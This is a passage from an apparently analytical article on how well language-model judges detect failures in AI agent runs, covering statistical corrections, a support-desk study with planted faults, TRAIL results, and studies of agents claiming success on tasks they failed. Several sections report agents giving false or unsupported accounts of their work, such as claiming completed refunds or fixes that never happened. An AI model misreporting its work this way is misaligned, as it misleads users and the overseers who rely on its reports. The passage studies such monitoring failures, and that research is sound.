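judge's limit = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × true limit

For the invented judge and a limit of 10% on the true failure rate, the threshold for the judge's raw rate is 2.9%. An operator who used 10% as the threshold instead would approve an agent that failed on up to 47% of its runs.

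The test then further lowers the share of runs the judge may flag, sometimes by a lot, to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated recall and false-alarm rate. Suppose people label 100 runs, 10 of which failed, and the judge checks another 10,000. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the invented judge would have to flag less than about 0.3% of runs for the agent to pass at the usual 5% significance level. But it flags 1% of sound runs, so the test would almost certainly reject even a perfect agent. Using the 100 human labels alone, the operator could approve an agent with four or fewer failures among those 100 runs.

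Feng and colleagues work out a condition for when adding a judge beats using human labels alone, and it is hard to meet when failures are rare. If the limit on the failure rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%, a judge with 95% recall meets the condition at 99% specificity but not at 95%.

Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that the labelled cases come from the same population as the rest. They also assume that the human labels are correct and that the judge is more likely to flag a failure than a sound case. They warn that their approximations may be less accurate when the labelled sample is very small or when failures are rare, as they are in the most reliable agents. Their experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of single replies, so nobody has yet shown how well the test works on agent runs.

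### When agreement is informative

Defenders of agreement figures can fairly reply that the 91.1% example depends on an unbalanced test set. If half the runs failed, the same judge would score 59.5%, and few people would trust it. On a balanced set, agreement is the average of recall and specificity, and kappa equals J.

A balanced set also limits how many failures a high score can hide. Even if every disagreement is a missed failure, recall can't be lower than

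1 − (1 − agreement) / b

A judge with 95% agreement must have caught at least 90% of failures if half the runs failed, but may have caught only 50% if a tenth of them did. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, where 56 of the 100 runs had failed, 86% agreement guaranteed a recall of at least 75%, and actual recall was 96%. If a paper also reports recall and false alarms, a developer can work out what to expect at a different failure rate, as long as the mix of easy and subtle faults is similar.

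Another reply is that many developers only want to know which of two agents is better, and a judge that misses most failures can still be good enough for that. If the judge is better than chance and has the same recall and specificity for both agents, it will flag the worse agent more often. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that a judge that behaves consistently is enough to recover the correct ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more.

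The invented judge would flag 2.9% of runs by an agent that fails 10% of the time and 4.8% by one that fails 20% of the time. It would rank the agents correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 10 percentage points to 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 1,600 runs per agent, compared with about 200 if the verdicts were perfect. The extra runs may be worthwhile because a judge's verdicts cost little.

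The weak point is the assumption that the judge's recall is the same for both agents. Suppose the agent that fails 20% of the time fails only in subtle ways, and the hypothetical judge catches 10% of those failures. The judge would then flag 2.8% of that agent's runs, slightly fewer than the 2.9% it flags for the agent that fails half as often.

Real rankings can also vary with the judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges assess about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems and compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each ordered two pairs differently from the human ranking, two judges each ordered six differently, and one ordered 15 differently. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that even a high correlation between rankings can mislead, because it is easier to achieve with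 many systems of very different quality. A judge can correctly order systems that differ widely and still fail to separate the best few, which are often the ones a developer is choosing between.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions in maths and biology, and two judges marked the answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology, but raw verdicts from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

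Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 much less reliably than it graded Qwen, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38. The correction divides by J, so a small J turns any mismatch in the assumed error rates into a large error in the result. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large.

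These were answers to exam questions, and a J of 0.09 is barely better than chance, so a good judge of agent runs should do much better. But raw verdicts can also mislead in less extreme cases. In the maths results, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges' J values were higher and more similar, yet both judges' raw verdicts put Gemma 3 about four points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before using one set of error rates for both, so a developer comparing two agents would need people to label runs from each.

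## Whether the judge sees the failure and is asked to look for it

A judge's recall depends on the model behind it, but also on which part of a run developers have it read and what they tell it to look for. These choices rarely matter in chat, where the judge always sees the reply it is judging. An agent, however, can fail in a step that its reply never mentions. The refund agent could have sent the customer the same message if it had run the eligibility check and she had passed, even though it actually skipped the check.

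### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi tested both choices on the simulated support desk. A script handles each request correctly in six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The payment tool will pay out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment service would, so a run can break the rules and still pay the right amount.

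The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. A program made each faulty run by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying the tool calls, so their results came from the simulation. The labels are therefore exact and don't depend on human reviewers. Each faulty run has a correct original that differs from it only because of the fault.

With the originals, Mohammadi could calculate what he calls paired discrimination:

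paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The score is 100 points for a judge that flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 for one that flags both equally often.

Two of the judges used Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model. Both prompts contained the shop's rules and a list of possible faults. One judge read only the request and the final reply, and was told to judge the reply. The other read the whole run and was told to check each step. In the table, "paired" means paired discrimination in percentage points.

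| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
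| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |

For the first four types, the reply-only judge received identical text for a faulty run and its original, so it could not detect the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the originals just as often.

The judge's recall varied because some faults can occur only in certain kinds of request. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only if it issues a refund, and the judge often flagged refunds even when the agent had made no mistake. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, compared with 10 of the other 66 correct runs.

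The usual correction for false alarms, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from recall, would not have exposed this. The judge flagged 74% of runs with skipped eligibility checks and 33% of all correct runs, so its Youden's J was a respectable-looking 0.41, even though it detected none of the skipped checks. The correction works only if the correct runs involve the same kinds of request as the faulty ones.

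Separating the faults by their consequences doesn't help either. After pairing, the reply-only judge's detections all come from the two types of fault that changed the reply. They amount to 39 points for runs that ended with the wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 5 points for runs in which the fault left the outcome intact. The unpaired rates were 84% and 45%, which make the judge look best at catching the failures that matter most.

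The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). If it were that high and 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

Giving a model all the steps doesn't guarantee that it will use them. With the same step-checking prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a paired discrimination of about zero.

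### Seeing the steps or being told to check them

The two Qwen judges received different inputs and different instructions from Mohammadi. He published his predictions, then ran all four combinations of input and instructions to separate their effects. He also added the missing originals, which brought the number of correct runs to 141.

| Judge reads | Judge's task | Correct runs flagged | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
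|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | 46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −1 | 49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 69 | 60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 100 | 53 |

The judge could detect faults that leave the reply unchanged only if it saw the agent's steps, whatever its instructions. The −1 comes from one verdict that changed between two runs of identical text.

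The judge's instructions mattered less than whether it saw the steps, and their effect depended on the fault. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It caught only 32 of the 50 lookups for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

The first row of the table is the closest to judging chat, because the judge reads a request and a reply and decides whether the reply is good. Validating a judge on chat tests it in roughly that set-up.

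This test also showed that the reply-only judge's recall meant little. Mohammadi updated the software that ran the model between the two experiments but kept the same prompt and runs. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the judge's recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination was zero both times.

### Promises the judge did not check

The step judge's clearest failure in the study was on invented promises. It caught only 9 of 50, even though it had everything it needed to catch them. The shop's rules allow a reply to assert only what the agent has found out, and the prompt lists unsupported claims among the possible faults.

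The judge caught one of the four invented promises, a €10 voucher offered as an apology, in all 8 runs where it appeared. It caught the other three (a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription and a courier collection) only once in 42 runs. In one case, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that nothing in the run mentioned. The judge went through the six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure and accepted the run with 92% confidence.

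Mohammadi searched the judge's explanations for keywords and found that the judge had discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 misses. In at least 11, it had named the invented promise and accepted it. Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost without helping, because it missed mostly the same failures each time.

Giving this model the evidence and instructions to use it was therefore not enough. Qwen 2.5 14B is small and dates from 2024, so a stronger model might well catch these promises, but Mohammadi tested no large models. The result also depends on only four sentences. A developer could check the final reply separately, with a prompt that compares each claim with the tool results, though the study didn't try this.

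### Planted faults and natural ones

The step judge's near-perfect scores on planted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi ran Qwen 2.5 14B as the support agent on 60 requests. A rule-checking program and a check of the outcome found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step judge flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session.

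The planted failures were easier to spot because they all ended with the message "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which plainly leaves the request unresolved. In the seven natural failures that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution.

With 13 failures, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 19% to 75%. The real uncertainty is larger, because 10 of the 13 came from the same kind of request, in which the shop had already refunded the order. The agent and the judge were also the same model, which may have made the judge more likely to accept the agent's reasoning.

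The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failures. These failures showed in the reply, so seeing only the reply isn't always a disadvantage. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, while the step judge flagged 4, so neither judge was clearly better.

Some of the planted faults also contained a clue that natural faults may not. When the planted fault was a wrong refund amount, the reply still stated the correct amount, so a judge that saw the steps could notice the mismatch. In its own runs, the agent always stated the amount it had paid. The mismatch doesn't explain the results on skipped checks, because the judge caught those even when the amounts matched.

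The rule-checking program had the same problem with natural runs. Its eight rules caught every skipped eligibility check with no false alarms on the correct runs, and it costs almost nothing to run, so catching that fault doesn't require a language model. But the rules missed every repeated order lookup. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the script's exact sequence of steps, which caught all 50 repeated lookups. It also flagged 27 of the 47 natural runs that had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated the same case more than once.

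### Finding every error in a long run

A support-desk run takes about six steps, so the judge has little to read. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 148 much longer runs by two kinds of agent. One searched the web to answer questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the other fixed bugs in real software projects from the SWE-bench benchmark. The records of the software runs averaged about 617,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Three of the eight models tested couldn't fit those records into a single prompt.

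Four annotators with debugging experience found 841 errors, nearly six per run, and recorded the category and location of each. Annotating and verifying each run took about two hours.

A judge had to do the same job from one reading of the record, listing every error, choosing the right category from more than 20, and copying out the ID of the step where it occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint score, which requires both the right category and the right step, of 18.3% on the web searches and 5.0% on the software runs. The paper's headline figure of 11% is roughly the average of the two.

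The task behind that figure is far harder than deciding whether a run failed, so the figure doesn't measure the share of failed runs that a judge detects. Many of the errors also didn't make a run fail. For example, one agent printed a tool's entire output when its instructions limited it to 500 characters, and the annotators counted this as an error of medium impact. Formatting errors and departures from instructions make up 42% of all the errors.

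TRAIL can't measure how well judges detect faulty runs, because annotators found at least one error in 144 of its 148 runs. A judge that called every run faulty would be right 97% of the time, and its false alarms could appear only in the other four runs.

The judges also rated each run from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the agent followed its instructions and completed the task. On the web searches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of that quality had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings, the highest of any model, but its joint score was only 4.7%. A judge's ratings can therefore agree moderately with human ratings even when the judge does very badly at listing a run's errors.

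### Newer results on TRAIL

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They also tried having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and assess the run as a whole. The table includes the 2025 result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Judge | Web searches: right step | Web searches: step and category | Software: right step | Software: step and category |
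|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, one reading | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they judged a whole run at once, even though the team left out the runs that didn't fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct reply about 96% of the time on JudgeBench, where it compared two short replies, so its skill at that task didn't carry over to judging whole runs. GPT-5.4 did much better when it judged one step at a time, and Madvil and colleagues conclude that the whole-run method had limited the models' performance.

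The low scores may partly come from judges noticing an error but naming the wrong step. Madvil and colleagues define the "right step" score as the share of steps named by the judge that annotators had also marked. Annotators marked 383 of the 977 steps in the web searches, so picking steps at random would score about 39%. All three newer models scored below that with a single reading. They are unlikely to be worse than chance at noticing errors, so they probably often copied the wrong ID from a huge file or named a step close to the one the annotators had chosen.

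There are also reasons to be cautious about the high scores. The team works for Deepchecks, which developed the step-by-step method, and used a separate model to translate its findings into TRAIL's categories. Under the team's definition, a judge also isn't penalized for errors it fails to report.

A high score for locating errors also doesn't guarantee good verdicts on whole runs. By default, the Deepchecks method fails a run if any step fails. The software runs average about 33 steps. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each sound step, it would fail a sound run of that length about half the time (1 − 0.98³³ = 0.49). TRAIL has too few sound runs to show whether this happens.

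### Specialised judges and uncounted false alarms

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, simplified the task by dividing it by type of error rather than by step. They gave six Claude Sonnet 4 judges the whole run, with repeated messages removed, and had each look for one kind of problem: inconsistent reasoning, wasted effort, departures from the plan, poor plans, wrong choice of tool, or incorrect use of a tool.

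On 59 of TRAIL's web-search runs, the six specialised judges together found 267 of the 281 labelled errors (95%), while TRAIL's own judge prompt found 154 (55%). The specialised judges also named the right step for 86% of the errors, compared with 49% for TRAIL's prompt.

These figures measure recall. The study also reports precision for each judge, but those numbers only add up if the calculation covers just the 281 labelled errors. For example, the judge of tool use found 124 of the 128 errors in its category and had 17 "false positives", which were real errors that belonged to another judge's category. The study therefore didn't count false alarms on sound steps, and criticising one didn't lower a judge's score.

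So we can't tell from the 95% whether the judges found the errors precisely or criticised almost everything. There is some evidence that the judge of wasted effort was too harsh. Each judge also gave every run an overall score, and when Jia and colleagues grouped these scores into three levels, this judge matched the human score on only 36% of runs. The researchers suggest it marked runs down for problems that had little to do with efficiency. The other five judges matched people on 70% to 88% of runs, which would be unlikely if they had objected to everything.

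The comparison with TRAIL's judge also gives the specialised judges an advantage, because the team refined their prompts on the other half of the same web-search runs and included examples from that half. TRAIL's judge also had a description of the agent, but it was not tuned in this way. Without false-alarm rates for both methods, we can't tell how much of the 40-point difference reflects better judging.

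People also read the output of TRAIL's judge and decided whether it had identified each error. It had identified 55% of all errors, 79% of high-impact errors and 23% of low-impact errors. The judge was evidently far better at noticing serious errors than one would infer from the 11% joint score, though this test used a different model and only the web searches.

### Detecting a failure and locating it

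As with the unmet criteria in *iOSWorld*, a judge doesn't have to find every error to reject a run. The 59 runs that Jia and colleagues used averaged nearly five errors each. If a judge had a 55% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, it would miss all five in about 2% of runs (0.45⁵ = 0.018). Errors in the same run probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be higher. But a judge with a mediocre score for finding errors could still flag most of the runs that contain them.

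A judge that correctly rejects a run may still score low on locating the fault, because it isn't always clear where the fault occurred. In Mohammadi's planted early stops, the fault is an action that never happened, and he labelled it at the last step the agent took. Of the 44 early stops that the step judge detected in the second experiment, it named that step in 6 and the missing next step in 18. Naming the missing step is just as reasonable, but it counts as wrong under his labels.

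The same problem may explain why the judges in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* often named neighbouring steps instead of the same one.

Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost every run on the support desk, so it was useless for deciding which ones were faulty. But when it flagged a faulty run, it named the right step 75% of the time, so it would have looked quite capable on a test made up only of failed runs.

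Which skill matters depends on the developer's purpose. A shop that wants to stop a bad refund needs a reliable verdict on the whole run before the money is sent, but it can tolerate some errors about which step went wrong. An engineer who wants to repair the agent has to find that step, but can tolerate some false alarms because a person will check them.

### Judging every step of a computer task

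*OSWorld-Pro* measures both skills on the same runs. It has 305 computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Annotators labelled every step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task, and a second person labelled the steps independently. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about 82 cents per task.

The judge received the entire run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, whereas the Universal Verifier keeps only the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. Claude, Gemini and the open models returned errors on requests that large, so all the results come from GPT-5.6 models.

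The judge answered four questions for each step. The table gives its scores and the second person's, measured against the annotators' labels. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which gives the rarer answer to each question as much weight as the common one.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible at this point? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
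| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising when a subgoal was complete. Over whole runs, it gave the right final verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the second person. This is good evidence for the optimistic view because it comes from long runs and a recent model.

The judge did much worse at explaining what happened along the way. Annotators said the subgoal was infeasible in 15.3% of cases, for example because the menu option it called for didn't exist. The judge said so in only 5.1% of cases, so it caught at most about a third of the infeasible subgoals. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model with reasoning turned off said "infeasible" in 9.7% of cases.

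The team suggests that feasibility is partly subjective, because an option may seem missing until someone finds it in a submenu. That may explain some of the gap, but the two people agreed on feasibility with a kappa of 0.85, so most cases were clear to them.

When the benchmark ranks agents, it uses the annotators' labels to decide which subgoals were feasible. This protects the rankings from the judge's weakness. A judge of live runs would have no such labels and would have to work out whether an agent had failed at a feasible subgoal or sensibly given up on an infeasible one.

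The 94.1% also doesn't measure how often the judge would be right about a whole task. An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If errors were independent across subgoals, the judge would get at least one subgoal wrong in about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals, and the second person would do so in about a third. Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, and not every error changes the overall verdict, so the rate of wrong verdicts should be lower. *OSWorld-Pro* reports the judge's accuracy only on subgoals and on the share of them completed, not how many failed tasks the judge passed.

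## Whether judges mistake a claim of success for success

A judge that reads every step of a run also reads what the agent says about its own work. An agent may claim to have completed a task it failed, which is called a false success. The judge may accept that claim, much as Mohammadi's step-checking judge accepted promises that nothing in the run supported.

### How a closing message could mislead a judge

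In a chat comparison, the reply is the finished product. Clear and confident replies may well be better on average, and raters like clarity. A judge that rewards fluency and confidence can therefore agree with human raters fairly often without checking much else.

An agent's closing message only describes work done outside the message. The refund agent could have sent the same message after a successful run, so a cue that helped the judge in chat may be no help in detecting the agent's failure.

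In an example from Lù and colleagues, a web agent tried several times to filter a list, never managed it, and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run. But the judge might have missed the failure even without the claim, so examples like this can't show how much such claims affect verdicts.

### A study of false success

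The most detailed test comes from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Most of its data is from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the environment with the expected one to determine whether each run succeeded. Advani collected 9,876 public runs by agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 1,730 of the runs had failed.

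He then sorted the failed runs by their closing messages, using two lists of text patterns. One list matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "refund of $". The other matches admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed".

| Closing message contains | Label | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only claims of completion | False success | 616 |
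| Only admissions or hand-offs | Honest failure | 753 |
| Both or neither | Ambiguous | 361 |

False successes made up 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

Advani tested five judges on about 300 of the runs, split about evenly among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the user's task and how confident it was, and Advani combined the two answers into a score for how suspect the run looked. The judges read the runs in several versions. One was complete, one omitted the closing message, and one omitted everything the agent had said, leaving the customer's messages, the tool calls and their results. Three judges also received the benchmark's task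 specification, which describes the customer's situation and lists the actions the agent should take.

The table shows how well each judge separated false successes from true ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Complete run | No closing message | No agent messages | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
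| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

Two other prompts, a five-point checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, produced no score above 0.590. With about 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error on the best score is about ±0.08, so many of the differences in the table could be noise, but every judge was close to chance.

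The results with the task specification are the most surprising, because a judge that had it could compare the agent's calls with a list of the correct ones. Judges with written criteria also caught over 90% of failed runs in the two phone benchmarks. But those benchmarks included every kind of failure, whereas Advani's main test leaves out runs in which the agent admitted it had failed, which are presumably the easiest to catch.

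### Why honest failures looked worse

Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. Across all five judges and all five prompts, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges rated the honest failure as more suspect than the false success in 70% to 82% of pairs.

Advani is too harsh in describing these scores as running against the truth, because both kinds of run had failed. A perfect judge would reject them all with equal confidence and score 0.5. A judge is right to reject a run in which the agent says it can't process the refund. Its mistake is to be less confident that a run failed when the agent falsely says it has processed the refund.

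A judge can also reasonably believe an agent that admits failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted claims in nine reports, all of which said the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

When most agents succeed, it is reasonable for a judge to believe a claim of success. If every successful run in Advani's data ended with such a claim, about 93% of the claims would come from successful runs. But the claim can't help a judge tell a false success from a true one, since both contain it. A judge that believed whatever the agent said would score about 0.5 on that comparison, and close to 0 when comparing false successes with honest failures. The actual scores are not far from these.

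### How much the wording matters

Advani concludes that judges take confident closing language as proof of completion, but this does not appear to be the main problem. Removing the closing message raised the five judges' average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing everything the agent said gave an average of 0.54.

Even when the judges couldn't see the closing message, they still found honest failures more suspect than failures the agent claimed as successes. Something else in those runs must have influenced them, and the tool calls are one likely candidate. An agent that gives up often transfers the customer to a human and changes nothing, while an agent that claims success has often done something that resembles the request, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

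A smaller test isolates the effect of wording better. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages as confident reports of success, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. On the 45 runs with explicit admissions of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11 (24%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 39%). A false claim can change a judge's verdict, but usually didn't in this test. The judges' bigger weakness seems to be that they couldn't tell from the tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing.

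### What the judges were asked

Part of that weakness may come from the prompts, which had judges decide whether the agent had completed the task the user requested and don't appear to have included the company's rules. Suppose the refund agent pays $80 to a customer who isn't eligible. The database ends up in the wrong state, so the run counts as a failure. But the agent did what the customer asked, so a judge that marks the task as completed has answered the question in its prompt correctly.

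The same run shows a limit of the labels. "Your refund of $80 is on its way" matches the pattern for a claim of completion, so the run would count as a false success even though the refund was on its way. The patterns record what the agent said, and the program records whether the final state was right, but neither checks whether the statement was true. If the agent had opened with "I am sorry about the headphones", the message would have matched both lists and the run would have counted as ambiguous.

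A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200, so the patterns sort closing messages well. The study doesn't report how many of the 616 false successes were false statements and how many were true statements about an action that broke the rules. A judge needs to check the record to catch the first kind and know the rules to catch the second. But missing rules can't fully explain the judges' errors, since the judges did little better when they had the list of expected actions.

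### A classifier that beat the judges

Advani also trained a simple text classifier on runs already labelled as false or true successes. It counts words and two-word phrases and feeds the counts into a set of decision trees. If people can review only 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes when the classifier selects the runs, 13% when the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, selects them, and 10% when they are selected at random. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

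The two headline figures come from different mixes of runs. The reported recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of all runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. Correcting for this doesn't help the judge much, because at its measured error rates it would find about 15% of the false successes in the classifier's mix.

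The classifier's recall would probably be lower than 72% on a new task. Its recall at the study's three flag rates implies an AUROC of roughly 0.91 or more. Its AUROC was 0.94 when Advani split the runs at random, which let it train on other attempts at the tasks in the test, and 0.83 when the test contained only unfamiliar tasks. The 72% therefore seems to come from familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.83 typically corresponds to a recall of around 45% at the same flag rate, which is still about three times the judge's.

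The classifier had also been trained on thousands of labelled runs, while the judges were given none. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67, only slightly above the best judge's 0.64. Two other classifiers also scored about 0.67. Adding 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain raised a simpler logistic regression version to 0.83 but made the decision trees worse.

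The performance of text classifiers can even depend on which model simulates the customer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, by how much their wording differed from that of successful runs. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer, the method's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547.

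Advani's classifier is a good option for a company that has plenty of labelled runs from its own agent. Like the judges, it uses surface cues. When Advani rewrote the honest failures as confident claims, the classifier's verdict changed on 20% of them, about as often as the judges' verdicts did. Half of its flags were false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs people should review.

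### The second benchmark

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Of the 1,879 runs that failed the benchmark's tests, the agent recorded "success" in 1,425 and "fail" in 454.

Three judges read 200 of the 1,879 runs and decided whether each agent had completed its task. The best AUROC was 0.54, but the results are hard to use because every run had failed, so a perfect judge would have said "no" every time and scored about 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls, without the results that came back, and in one version they didn't see the task.

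The classifier scored 0.95 on the same kind of data, but the comparison has the same problem. The classifier learned to predict from the calls whether an agent that had failed would claim success, which a developer can read directly in the status field. AppWorld shows that false claims of success are common among coding agents, at least with the older models in that data, such as GPT-4o, but it provides almost no evidence about whether judges can detect them.

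### Newer judges

Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of Advani's judges, and much stronger models have come out since. No one seems to have rerun the test with the best judges of late 2026, but several related studies give some idea of what a rerun might find.

The closest study is by Naagarajan and Streif, who had Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, judge 660 tau-bench runs. Its AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance. This gives Advani little support, because the judge called 99% of the runs failures and so rarely mistook a claim of success for success. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that the transcript often didn't show whether a run had succeeded, since some tasks require no change to the database and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. Mistral Small is also far from the strongest judge available.

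In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 reported a problem in 72% of 29 failed runs from tau-bench's retail tasks, even with its reasoning mode off. An earlier method, AgentRx, reported a problem in 86%. Every run in the test had failed, so a judge that always reported a problem would have scored 100%. Scores much higher than Advani's therefore may not mean that these judges are better at detecting failures.

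The best evidence on a current model comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one conversation, an agent said it had fixed a database error by making sure the missing tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same error, because the agent's code discarded every command that would have created a table.

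The team checked 435 reports by agents against the records of their work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They then gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 419 of the reports and their records. In one version, they asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, the model picked out each checkable claim and compared it with the record, guided by a list of common problems from the team's earlier cases. FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93%, about 13 points higher than the first version.

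So a strong judge that has the record and checks each claim against it can detect most false reports. Even the simple request, at about 80%, did far better than Advani's results would suggest. But the two tasks differ, because an agent can describe its work accurately and still have done the wrong thing, as the refund agent did when it skipped the eligibility check. In such a case there would be no false claim for FaithDetector to detect. The annotators also saw only what the judge saw, as in *MM-ToolSandBox*, so both could miss the same errors.

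Other researchers establish the facts without the judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program identifies which files an agent opened. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 uses that list and the agent's report to decide whether the agent claimed to have read files it never opened. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recomputes the result of each run and compares it with what the agent claimed. The claims were easy to recognise, since two annotators agreed on whether the agent had claimed success in 48 of 50 closing messages. Both methods need an independent way to establish the facts, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* had to exclude 11 tasks that lacked one.

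### Misleading screens

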